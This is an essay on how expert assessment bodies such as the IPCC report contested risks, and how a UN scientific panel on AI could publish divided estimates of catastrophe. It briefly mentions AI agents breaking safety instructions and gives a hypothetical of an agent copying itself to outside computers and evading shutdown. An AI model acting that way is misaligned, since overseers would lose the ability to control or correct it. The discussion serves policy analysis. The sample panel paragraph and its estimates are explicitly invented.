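The founding of assessment bodies is the part of this history that applies best to AI. UNSCEAR began work in the middle of a dispute that it still hasn't settled, and the IPCC's founders did not wait for proof that people were warming the planet. If anything, a body that can commission a common account is more necessary when a subject is poorly understood, provided it works quickly enough. The ozone panels' interval of two or three years is a better guide for AI than the IPCC's longer one, but even two or three years may be too long.

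UNSCEAR's method of working through rival assumptions also suits AI well. A panel can work out what would follow if AI systems sought power, and what would follow if they didn't, without first deciding whether they will. Its estimates would span a wide range, but UNSCEAR's 1958 estimates had value despite a forty-fold range.

The case for a treaty that governments can revise is less secure. Montreal's negotiators were fortunate that decisive evidence, from the Ozone Trends Panel, arrived within six months. Comparable evidence about AI may never arrive, or may arrive only after the damage is done. Governments reviewing an AI agreement could then each interpret new evidence to fit what they already believed, and fail to agree on a reason to change the rules even though they had a procedure for doing so.

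## How can a panel report a risk its members disagree about?

A panel whose members disagree can report what each group thinks, what evidence it relies on, and what would change its mind. Publishing only what every member accepts is quicker and sounds more authoritative, but it tends to leave out the worst outcomes, since experts usually agree least about those. The IPCC's 2007 forecast of sea-level rise left them out for this reason.

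### Rapid ice flow and the 2007 forecast

In its fourth assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. Most of the projected rise came from seawater expanding as it warms, glaciers melting outside the polar regions, and the gradual response of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. But ice sheets can also lose ice quickly. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica disintegrated within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the ocean. The models of the time could not reproduce the collapse or the faster flow.

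According to RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, the IPCC handled such a disagreement by assuming that rapid ice flow would keep adding to sea level at the same rate for the rest of the century. Observations suggested that the rate had been between 0 and 0.7 mm a year from 1993 to 2003, which comes to at most 7 cm over a hundred years. The IPCC's range for sea-level rise made no allowance for the flow speeding up, which was the main worry.

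The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three others criticised the forecast in the journal *Science*. The IPCC's summary did mention that the ice sheets might contribute more, but its numbers gave the opposite impression, because the new range was narrower than the one in the previous assessment and its upper end was lower. The summary also left out the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, although the previous summary had given an estimate for it. The critics presumed that the IPCC's authors had been unable to agree, because recent observations had shown how poor the models were. As a result, policymakers received a more reassuring forecast even though scientists had learned that they understood the ice less well than they had thought.

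The full chapters did explain these limits, but few policymakers read them. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus focuses attention on the expected outcome, and that governments now had a greater need for "a full exploration of uncertainty". They saw a precedent in the ozone models that had failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists had worried about the chemical reactions those models left out, but assessments had generally played down the problem.

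A letter summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) answered the criticism, calling several of the article's statements misleading and disputing the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC also had reasonable grounds for caution, since it is hard to defend a number for a process that no model can represent. Oppenheimer's group had already pointed out, however, that the IPCC could have extrapolated from observations or asked experts for their judgement. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) blamed a more general "scientific reticence". He granted that caution has its merits but warned that we may regret it "if it serves to lock in future disasters".

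The drive for consensus was probably not the only cause. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues report in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023) that the first three IPCC assessments had also left rapid ice flow out of their projection tables. The scientists who wrote them considered a large Antarctic contribution within a century improbable, when it would have been more accurate to say that nobody knew. Kopp and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for cases where analysts don't know how a system works, or can't agree, so that reasonable people produce quite different probabilities from the same facts. Most of the disagreement about an AI catastrophe is of this kind.

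The IPCC did better in 2021. It compared several sets of projections, including one based on expert judgement and one that allowed for the collapse of tall ice cliffs, and published two ranges. It had medium confidence in the narrower range and low confidence in the wider one. It told governments that a sea-level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" could not be ruled out if emissions were very high (RealClimate, 2021). Two metres is more than three times the upper end of the 2007 range.

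The IPCC calls such possibilities "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", but its definition also includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Experts at a workshop in Paris in November 2025 objected that the label makes people think the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. They proposed "High Impact Potential" events instead, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). This is the participants' view and not IPCC policy, but the next assessment will be the first to have a whole chapter on the subject. An AI panel could avoid this confusion by not calling a risk "unlikely" when its probability is unknown.

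### Does an assessment need consensus to be authoritative?

The geographer Mike Hulme has asked whether scientific consensus makes an assessment more or less authoritative. He answered that the drive for consensus had become "a source of scientific weakness rather than of scientific strength", in an essay that the climate scientist and IPCC critic Judith Curry excerpted on a blog (Curry (2013)).

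In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a later book chapter, Hulme sets out the arguments for and against seeking consensus. The argument for it is that disciplined minds should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they don't, the public may suspect that the experts haven't tried hard enough to reconcile their views, or that bias has kept them from agreeing. Hulme thinks this picture of science is idealised, and cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts drew quite different conclusions from identical evidence.

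Hulme argues against requiring consensus mainly because it encourages experts to agree too early in order to protect the group's authority. Publishing credible minority views would show that the procedure was fair. Hulme also points out that courts and parliaments decide by majority and people still accept the results. The comparison is imperfect. A court has to reach a verdict, and a majority vote makes that verdict binding, but no vote can make a probability correct. The comparison better supports publishing dissent, which many courts do without losing their authority.

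The chapter also describes Miller's three conditions under which agreement is a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree come from diverse backgrounds. The UN Panel's membership is diverse, but AI researchers lack common standards for judging whether deception by an AI in a lab test is a bug or a warning. Even if forty of them agreed on a probability of catastrophe, that would not be very strong evidence.

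The most serious reply to Hulme is that people who want to delay action will exploit any visible dissent. Skeptical Science's *IPCC reflects scientific consensus on climate change* describes how opponents misrepresented one of Hulme's own papers as proof that the IPCC's consensus was "phoney". Similarly, an AI company opposed to a new rule could quote only a panel's least worried members, and a campaign group could quote only the most worried.

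Hiding dissent carries a risk too. If a body's authority depends on unanimity, critics can damage it by finding a single dissenter. The benefit of presenting a united front also depends on how much the field agrees. Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so a minority report on that point could give a few dissenters more prominence than their numbers justify. AI researchers are much more divided about catastrophe, and their disagreement is already public. A panel that concealed it would gain little and could lose a lot of trust.

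### Separate words for evidence and probability

The IPCC reports uncertainty in calibrated language, meaning fixed words tied to stated levels of confidence or probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains the rules.

Authors start by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. They then use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula, and authors have to explain their reasoning in the text. Confidence is separate from probability, so a panel can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

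When the evidence allows, authors can also state how probable an outcome is, using a second set of words.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Both scales appear in the IPCC's 2021 report. Allan, Arias and colleagues write in *Summary for Policymakers* that human influence is "very likely" the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s. They report only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" for human influence on the loss of Antarctic ice. Readers can tell from these terms that the first claim is much firmer than the second, and that the second is weaker more because the evidence is limited than because experts disagree.

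The ratings for evidence and agreement would suit AI panels well. A panel would have to replace "AI may cause a catastrophe" with a more specific claim and rate it, so readers could tell a well-documented laboratory result from a guess about 2040. Under IPCC rules, when the underlying processes are poorly known, authors should give only these two ratings, without a level of confidence or a likelihood. They also may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

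The likelihood scale is less suitable because it is too coarse at the lower end. Estimates of 0.1% and 30% both count as "unlikely", so a panel would have to give numbers to show the difference.

Calling an outcome "unlikely" can also mislead readers into thinking that scientists disagree about it. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 British residents read a scientist's forecast and judged whether the scientist agreed with colleagues. When the scientist called the outcome "unlikely", 48% inferred disagreement. When the scientist said there was "a small possibility", only 22% did, although readers took both phrases to mean a probability of around 20%. In another experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% did about as well as "a small probability". Numbers therefore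 have an advantage over "unlikely" even for readers who don't care about precision.

### Getting honest estimates from a committee

When panel members discuss a question before writing down their own answers, they tend to converge on one view and then become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each member write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. They also recommend formal elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements.

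An AI panel could begin by defining the exact outcome and date. Members would then privately write down a probability and their main reasons. After exchanging reasons and debating them, they would give a second estimate. The panel would publish both rounds so that readers could see whether the discussion had brought members closer together and which way they had moved. It could omit names, since some members work for AI companies or depend on governments for funding. Outside experts should probably take part as well, because even forty people chosen for balance between regions and disciplines are not a representative sample of the field.

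A signed minority view can show why a member disagrees, which a number can't. The IPCC's rules allow minority reports in the summaries, but according to Hulme's chapter, members rarely use the option. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC more favourably, saying that authors record alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments when they can't agree. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a long report chapter has room for disagreements that never reach the summary, the part that matters more to governments.

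The interim Safety Report showed in 2024 that a panel can publish a dissent without undermining its report, but that dissent concerned tone. Dissents would be more useful if members specified which sentence they dispute, how many of them share the objection, and what evidence would settle it. A panel should also keep dissents short, or one determined member could take up much of the report.

### "If X is observed, then Y"

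People who disagree about whether something will happen may still agree about what would follow if it did. In such cases, the IPCC rates the cause and the effect separately. It might have low confidence about whether a particular ice sheet will collapse but high confidence that the sea would rise by several metres if it did. A coastal city can use the second finding while scientists are still arguing about the first. An AI panel could similarly assess what would happen if an AI agent copied itself across thousands of outside computers, and whether anyone could shut it down, without deciding how probable the copying is.

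Conditional statements can also show in advance how members would respond to new evidence. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2% because they expected the attack.

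The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Anyone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and catastrophe after it a one-in-a-thousand chance, must put the overall chance of catastrophe at no less than one in 100,000 (1% of one in a thousand). That is ten times the person's original figure. The error does not damage Hickman's argument, and it shows another benefit of the method. When panel members write down conditional estimates, they can find contradictions that the words "very unlikely" would have hidden, and correct them before publication.

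### Combining ten estimates

Suppose a panel asks ten members for the probability that AI causes a lasting loss of human control by 2100. Five say 0.1%, three say 5% and two say 30%. A minister who wants a single figure could get any of three.

The median is the middle of the ordered list. With ten estimates, it is halfway between the fifth (0.1%) and the sixth (5%), which is 2.55%.

The mean is (5 × 0.1 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = 75.5 ÷ 10 = 7.55%.

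Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so 0.1% becomes 0.001001, 5% becomes 0.0526 and 30% becomes 0.4286. Multiplying the ten odds and taking the tenth root gives (0.001001⁵ × 0.0526³ × 0.4286²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.01104. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.01104 ÷ 1.01104, or about 1.1%.

The highest of these figures is nearly seven times the lowest, and no panel member gave any of them. If one member changed their estimate, some of the figures would also move much more than others.

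| Method | Result | If one member moves from 0.1% to 0.001% | If one member moves from 5% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.55% | 2.55% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 7.55% | 7.54% | 7.06% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If one member joins the sceptics, the median falls to a twenty-fifth of its value. The mean hardly changes, but the two most worried members account for almost 80% of it. The geometric mean drops by more than a third if one sceptic decides the risk is tiny rather than very small, a distinction few people can judge reliably.

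A government that thinks each member is equally likely to be right, and wants to calculate expected harm, should use the mean. Someone who thinks the highest estimates are probably exaggerated may prefer one of the other methods. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and would rather show readers the whole distribution.

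A government also needs the distribution more than any single figure. If a precaution were worth its cost only when the risk exceeded 3%, the mean would justify it but the other two figures would not, so whoever chose the method would in effect have made the decision. With the full list, the government would see that half the panel's estimates justify the precaution. It could then ask what the two groups disagree about and fund research on that. The mean alone wouldn't reveal the dispute, because it would be the same if all ten members had said 7.55%.

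### Should a panel publish such numbers at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore probabilities of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, none of which works for human extinction by AI.

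One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Panel members therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and the judgements in the 2022 forecasting tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

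A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, both would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would score better. A good record on elections or benchmarks therefore can't show whether someone's estimate of a very rare disaster is far too high.

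One political argument against putting a number on the risk is that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A number makes a guess look like a measurement, and a minister who relied on one could not explain to the public where it came from.

Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves refer to policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and different readers will understand "negligible" differently. Numbers also make it easier to track how opinion changes. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance, and by 11 February 2022 they gave it 70%, while some newspapers were still publishing confident denials. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting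 but doesn't fully answer the objection, because wars have happened before and the question was settled within weeks. Human extinction has no precedent, and an estimate of its chance by 2100 can't be checked so soon.

Aryeh Englander replied differently in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but people who fear an irreversible disaster can reasonably put the burden on the developers.

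The two sides are closer on what a panel should publish than on whether AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, and want every forecast to come with an explanation of its method and evidence. Hickman says the details of people's estimates of doom matter less than identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe. Both positions are reasons not to publish an average alone, but neither gives much reason to withhold a full list of estimates with the reasoning behind them.

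Ministers can already read famous people's guesses about the risk in the press, so withholding a panel's estimates would not keep numbers out of politics. A panel can offer something better by presenting its members' estimates as a record of what they believe and saying that nobody has measured the risk. The IPCC's rule for poorly understood processes suits this approach, because the panel as a body would rate the evidence and the level of agreement without assigning a likelihood. The individual estimates would appear separately.

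### A sample paragraph on loss of control

The paragraph below follows these rules. The members, their reasons and their estimates are invented, and the numbers come from the ten-person example. The conditional estimates assume that the least worried group gives the test result a 5% chance, the middle group 40% and the most worried group 80%. If the result occurred, the highest estimate would be 33 times the lowest, compared with 300 times today.

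> Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. AI agents have broken their safety instructions, both in and outside laboratory tests (robust evidence, high agreement). Experts do not know whether more capable systems could escape human control permanently (limited evidence, low agreement), and the panel does not give a likelihood. Ten members separately estimated the chance of a permanent escape by 2100. Five said 0.1%, three said 5% and two said 30%. These figures are the members' judgements, not measurements of the risk. Those who said 0.1% expect people to notice a misbehaving system and switch it off. Those who said 30% expect a sufficiently capable system to anticipate the attempt. If independent testers confirm by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself to outside computers and evade shutdown without human help, the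 three groups would raise their estimates to 1%, 9% and 33%. Otherwise, they would lower them to about 0.05%, 2% and 18%. One member considers the evidence on permanent loss of control stronger than "limited" and explains why in a signed note.

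## What makes a body legitimate when its experts disagree?

Readers can check a panel's conclusions by asking another specialist only when experts agree. Otherwise, that specialist may give a different answer, so readers judge the panel by who sits on it, who pays for it and how it treats members who lose an argument. The IPCC gained acceptance partly by giving governments a role in its work. The states that created the UN Panel gave governments no say over its text, so the Panel has to earn acceptance through its own conduct.

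### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, asked why only some scientific advice influences decisions. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn people about eruptions. They concluded that advice needs credibility, relevance (which they call "salience") and legitimacy all at once.

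*From regional climate models to usable information* explains that information is credible if it meets the standards of evidence that scientists generally accept, relevant if it helps people with the decisions they face, and legitimate if its producers were fair and unbiased and considered the values and interests of the people it affects.

Disagreement doesn't by itself make a report less credible. A panel can apply good standards to mixed evidence and report a mixed result, as UNSCEAR did on small doses of radiation. Catastrophic AI risk is harder because experts also disagree about the standards, such as how much a staged laboratory test can show. Some readers will call a panel unscientific if it relies on theoretical arguments, and others will call it negligent if it leaves them out.

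The effect of expert disagreement on a report's relevance depends on the decision. A divided report can still help a government decide whether to require independent tests of AI models, but it is much less helpful for decisions about an expensive treaty.

Disagreement among experts probably matters most for a body's legitimacy. The choice of members hardly matters if any forty qualified people would reach the same conclusion, but when experts disagree, whoever picks the members influences the answer, so governments and companies have good reason to fight over the seats.

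"Legitimacy" can also refer to whether a body has the right to do the work at all. A government can think a panel's procedures are fair and still object to its existence. Neither better procedures nor more agreement among scientists will satisfy that government.

The three qualities can conflict. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that heavy government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI.

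### What governments gain by approving a text

Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, comment on its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Their delegates go through each summary line by line with its scientific authors present. A sentence passes only if no government objects, and the authors can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support.

In return for this influence, governments give up some freedom to dispute the findings later. A delegation that has approved a sentence about sea level can hardly dismiss it in a negotiation as one scientist's opinion. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, write that the IPCC creates a "politically legitimized consensus" that governments usually don't question in the UN climate talks. They also value the process itself, because hundreds of scientists,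 and then governments, have to work out a shared account.

That process is slow. The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Governments can also remove content when they approve a report's summary. In Berlin in April 2014, they deleted figures from the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions because the figures grouped countries by income. Some middle-income countries feared that others would use the categories against them in negotiations for a new climate treaty. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer policymakers read.

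An AI panel that needed every government's consent would face the same pressure. The statement that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" might well remain, since it commits nobody to much. The UN Panel's finding that companies largely design their own safety tests would be at greater risk of being weakened, because a government with large AI companies has a motive to weaken it.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) offered a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while states were still negotiating. (AIGI is the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University's Martin School.) A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would draft the annual report, and an elected council of 40 member states would approve it. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts'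 wording or, if it failed to reach consensus, to approve the whole report.

A two-thirds majority of 40 states is 27 votes. No single government could delete a warning about loss of control, and 14 states could keep it in against the other 26. But 14 states could also block approval of the whole report, so a determined minority could still bargain over its contents.

Morse and colleagues expected the experts to disagree too. They recommended a norm of including every credible position, partly because this would make it easier for the committee to settle on a single report and would give readers useful information about the uncertainty.

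### How the UN Panel came to be independent

The first draft of the UN resolution, in March 2025, proposed two bodies. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people, and the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts. The final resolution created a single panel with no committee above it.

According to Oweke, states argued hard about government influence over the Panel. The developing countries' bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke negotiated for one of the two sides, but the final text is consistent with this account.

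Both positions are reasonable. A country with few AI researchers may be able to influence a scientific panel only through its government, whereas a rich country's universities and companies will supply candidates anyway. But if Uganda's government can influence the Panel, so can the governments of the United States and China, which have much more at stake in what the Panel writes about AI companies.

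Governments kept some indirect influence over the Panel. They appoint its members and can decline to renew its terms of reference. The UN General Assembly also gave itself the right to "hear views" in a discussion with the co-chairs up to twice a year, where governments can comment on the Panel's work but not edit it.

| Body | Who decides the final wording | What one government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
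| IPCC, summaries for policymakers | Governments, by consensus, with the authors present | Hold up a sentence |
| Proposal by Morse and colleagues | The experts, unless two thirds of a 40-state council overrule them | Add a dissenting footnote, if it sits on the council |
| Safety Report | The Chair | Object through its nominee, who may record a differing view |
| UN Panel | The Panel's members | Raise concerns at briefings |

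States also left the Panel without rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency". The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write and apply the rules for forty people who mostly meet online and know little about UN procedure.

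When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United Kingdom asked them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and "manage differences of opinion", and to publish what they decided. The July report contained no such rules. Bengio had told the Assembly at a June briefing that members could refuse to sign, but an oral answer is a poor substitute for a written procedure. Readers and any member who wants to dissent in 2027 should know in advance what will happen to the objection.

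Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN bureaucracy. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and sometimes give states self-serving advice about each other's mandates. States were unwilling to put the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted it to draw on several agencies. In practice, the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, though staff from other agencies take part. The United Nations says the secretariat doesn't direct the Panel's scientific work.

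Secretary-General António Guterres blurred the separation slightly at the launch in July. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the Panel "fully independent". He also warned that governments and the public will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps progressing before countries agree on common rules, and told governments, "Do not wait." That is a policy recommendation, which the Panel may not make. Guterres was entitled to give an opinion, but a sceptical government could easily take it for the Panel's. Bengio was more careful at the same event. According to UN Transcripts, he said that truth "gets distorted" when it mixes with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

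### Members' employers and the Panel's funders

Countries that disagreed about government influence agreed that technology companies should have none. The resolution still allows company employees to serve as members, but it bars UN staff and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

By Oweke's count, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Another member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank.

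There is a good argument for including people from industry, because companies hold much of the evidence about advanced AI and a panel of outsiders might misread it. Morse and colleagues would have kept company employees off their main expert committee but allowed up to three in each working group. This would have given the experts inside knowledge without giving companies a say in the final draft.

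Members' interests can bias them in either direction. An employee of an AI company may have reasons to play down a danger, although many company leaders talk freely about catastrophe. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and could be suspected of exaggerating the danger. A member's employer would matter less if experts agreed, because other scientists could easily spot a slanted conclusion, but when experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, a slanted conclusion can look just like an honest one.

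The Panel's main safeguard is disclosure. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their declarations up to date. As UN "experts on mission", they also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The resolution requires donations to be made public, but not the declarations of interest.

In June the European Union asked in its *EU Statement* (2026) how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, given its members' ties to technology companies, AI laboratories and national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to stop members' employers from taking part in or accessing the Panel's internal deliberations.

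The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on voluntary contributions. In its July report, it lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues, in Tech Policy Press, point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't distinguish money from help in kind. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they find it awkward that a body which warns about concentrated power depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. Tech Policy Press has also received money from the Omidyar Network, as its editors disclose below the article.

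### Five proposed reforms

Tucker and colleagues propose five reforms. Three concern how the Panel handles disagreement, and would have it publish its method, its deliberations and any rival scientific views. The Panel could adopt these three on its own. Tucker and colleagues also want it to use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is for each view.

The other two need help from member states and the UN Secretariat. One is to publish every member's interests and the details of every donation, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can require members to step aside from particular subjects. The other is to pay for the Panel from pooled contributions, so nobody can link a government's money to a particular product, and to separate its scientific work from the UN's technology office.

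Other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the most open of these approaches. They are probably right about AI, because readers have so few other ways to judge a contested conclusion.

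Publishing the deliberations is harder, because a member who works for an AI company, or lives under a government that punishes critics, may speak less freely if every remark goes on record. Summaries that give the arguments without the names would mostly avoid this. Pooled funding would be better than earmarked donations, but states would have to pay into the pool, and UNSCEAR's funding problems show that states can neglect even a respected committee.

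Tucker and colleagues also say it is unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's text as they do the IPCC's summaries. The UN's FAQ says they can't. The charge that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements is harder to answer, because without a published method outsiders can't tell how it settled them.

### The vote of 117 to 2

The General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026, the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote. According to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*,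 America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes Lovelace as saying "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". Two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, still serve on the Panel because members don't represent their governments.

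The United States also did not back the 2026 Safety Report, though it had backed the 2025 edition. Bengio said that it gave feedback on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond when a journalist asked why. The American government may have disliked something in the report or been avoiding international commitments in general.

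In explaining its vote, the United States disputed the UN's right to work on AI at all. None of its stated reasons concerned scientific disagreement, and Lovelace did not say that the evidence for catastrophic risk was weak or that the experts were too divided to report. The same objection would apply to a unanimous panel, perhaps more strongly, because unanimous experts would put more pressure on governments to regulate.

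A strong consensus among AI researchers might change other governments' minds, but it probably wouldn't have embarrassed the United States into changing its vote on the Panel. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, a few weeks before that vote, even though climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. It also left the World Health Organization that month.

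Ukraine also abstained for a reason other than scientific disagreement. It supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov, the Russian nominee, because of links to state institutions. Better procedures could address that kind of conflict of interest. The record gives no reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's positions.

American opposition matters more than one vote in 193 because the United States has, by the Panel's own figures, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The Panel can assess published research without American help, but most unreleased models are built in the United States, and it will struggle to learn much about them if the US government sees it as an intruder.

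### Does admitting disagreement cost trust?

Experts sometimes play down their differences because they fear the public will stop listening. Experiments suggest this fear is exaggerated when experts express ordinary uncertainty but has some basis when they openly disagree.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read short texts containing a figure, on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw the figure alone, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

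These results are encouraging for a panel that wants to publish ranges. But the experiments concerned facts about the present or the recent past, where statisticians broadly agree on the amount of uncertainty. The results may not carry over to a forecast about human extinction that two groups of scientists dispute.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared experiments on several kinds of uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects on audiences or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reported a survey experiment with about a thousand Americans, in which even a modest amount of dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental measures.

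Studies of "consensus messaging" test the opposite approach, telling people how many scientists agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 of these experiments on contested subjects, such as climate change. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but changed their own beliefs about the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

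An AI panel that shows its disagreements should therefore expect to lose some public support for the precautions people associate with its report. That isn't necessarily harmful, because if researchers really are divided, readers who become less certain have learned something true. Researchers also don't agree on the probability of catastrophe, so a panel can't honestly announce a consensus on it to get the modest benefit of such a message.

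These experiments also omit the comparison that matters most to a panel, between people who read about a disagreement and people who find out later that a panel concealed one. They compare the first group only with people who don't read about a disagreement. The participants are members of the public, while the Panel writes mainly for governments, and the British and European delegations have asked how it handles differences among its members.

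### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's most damaging mistake involved a failure to listen to objections. In one chapter of its 2007 report, it gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly, and no peer-reviewed study supported the date. It came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview.

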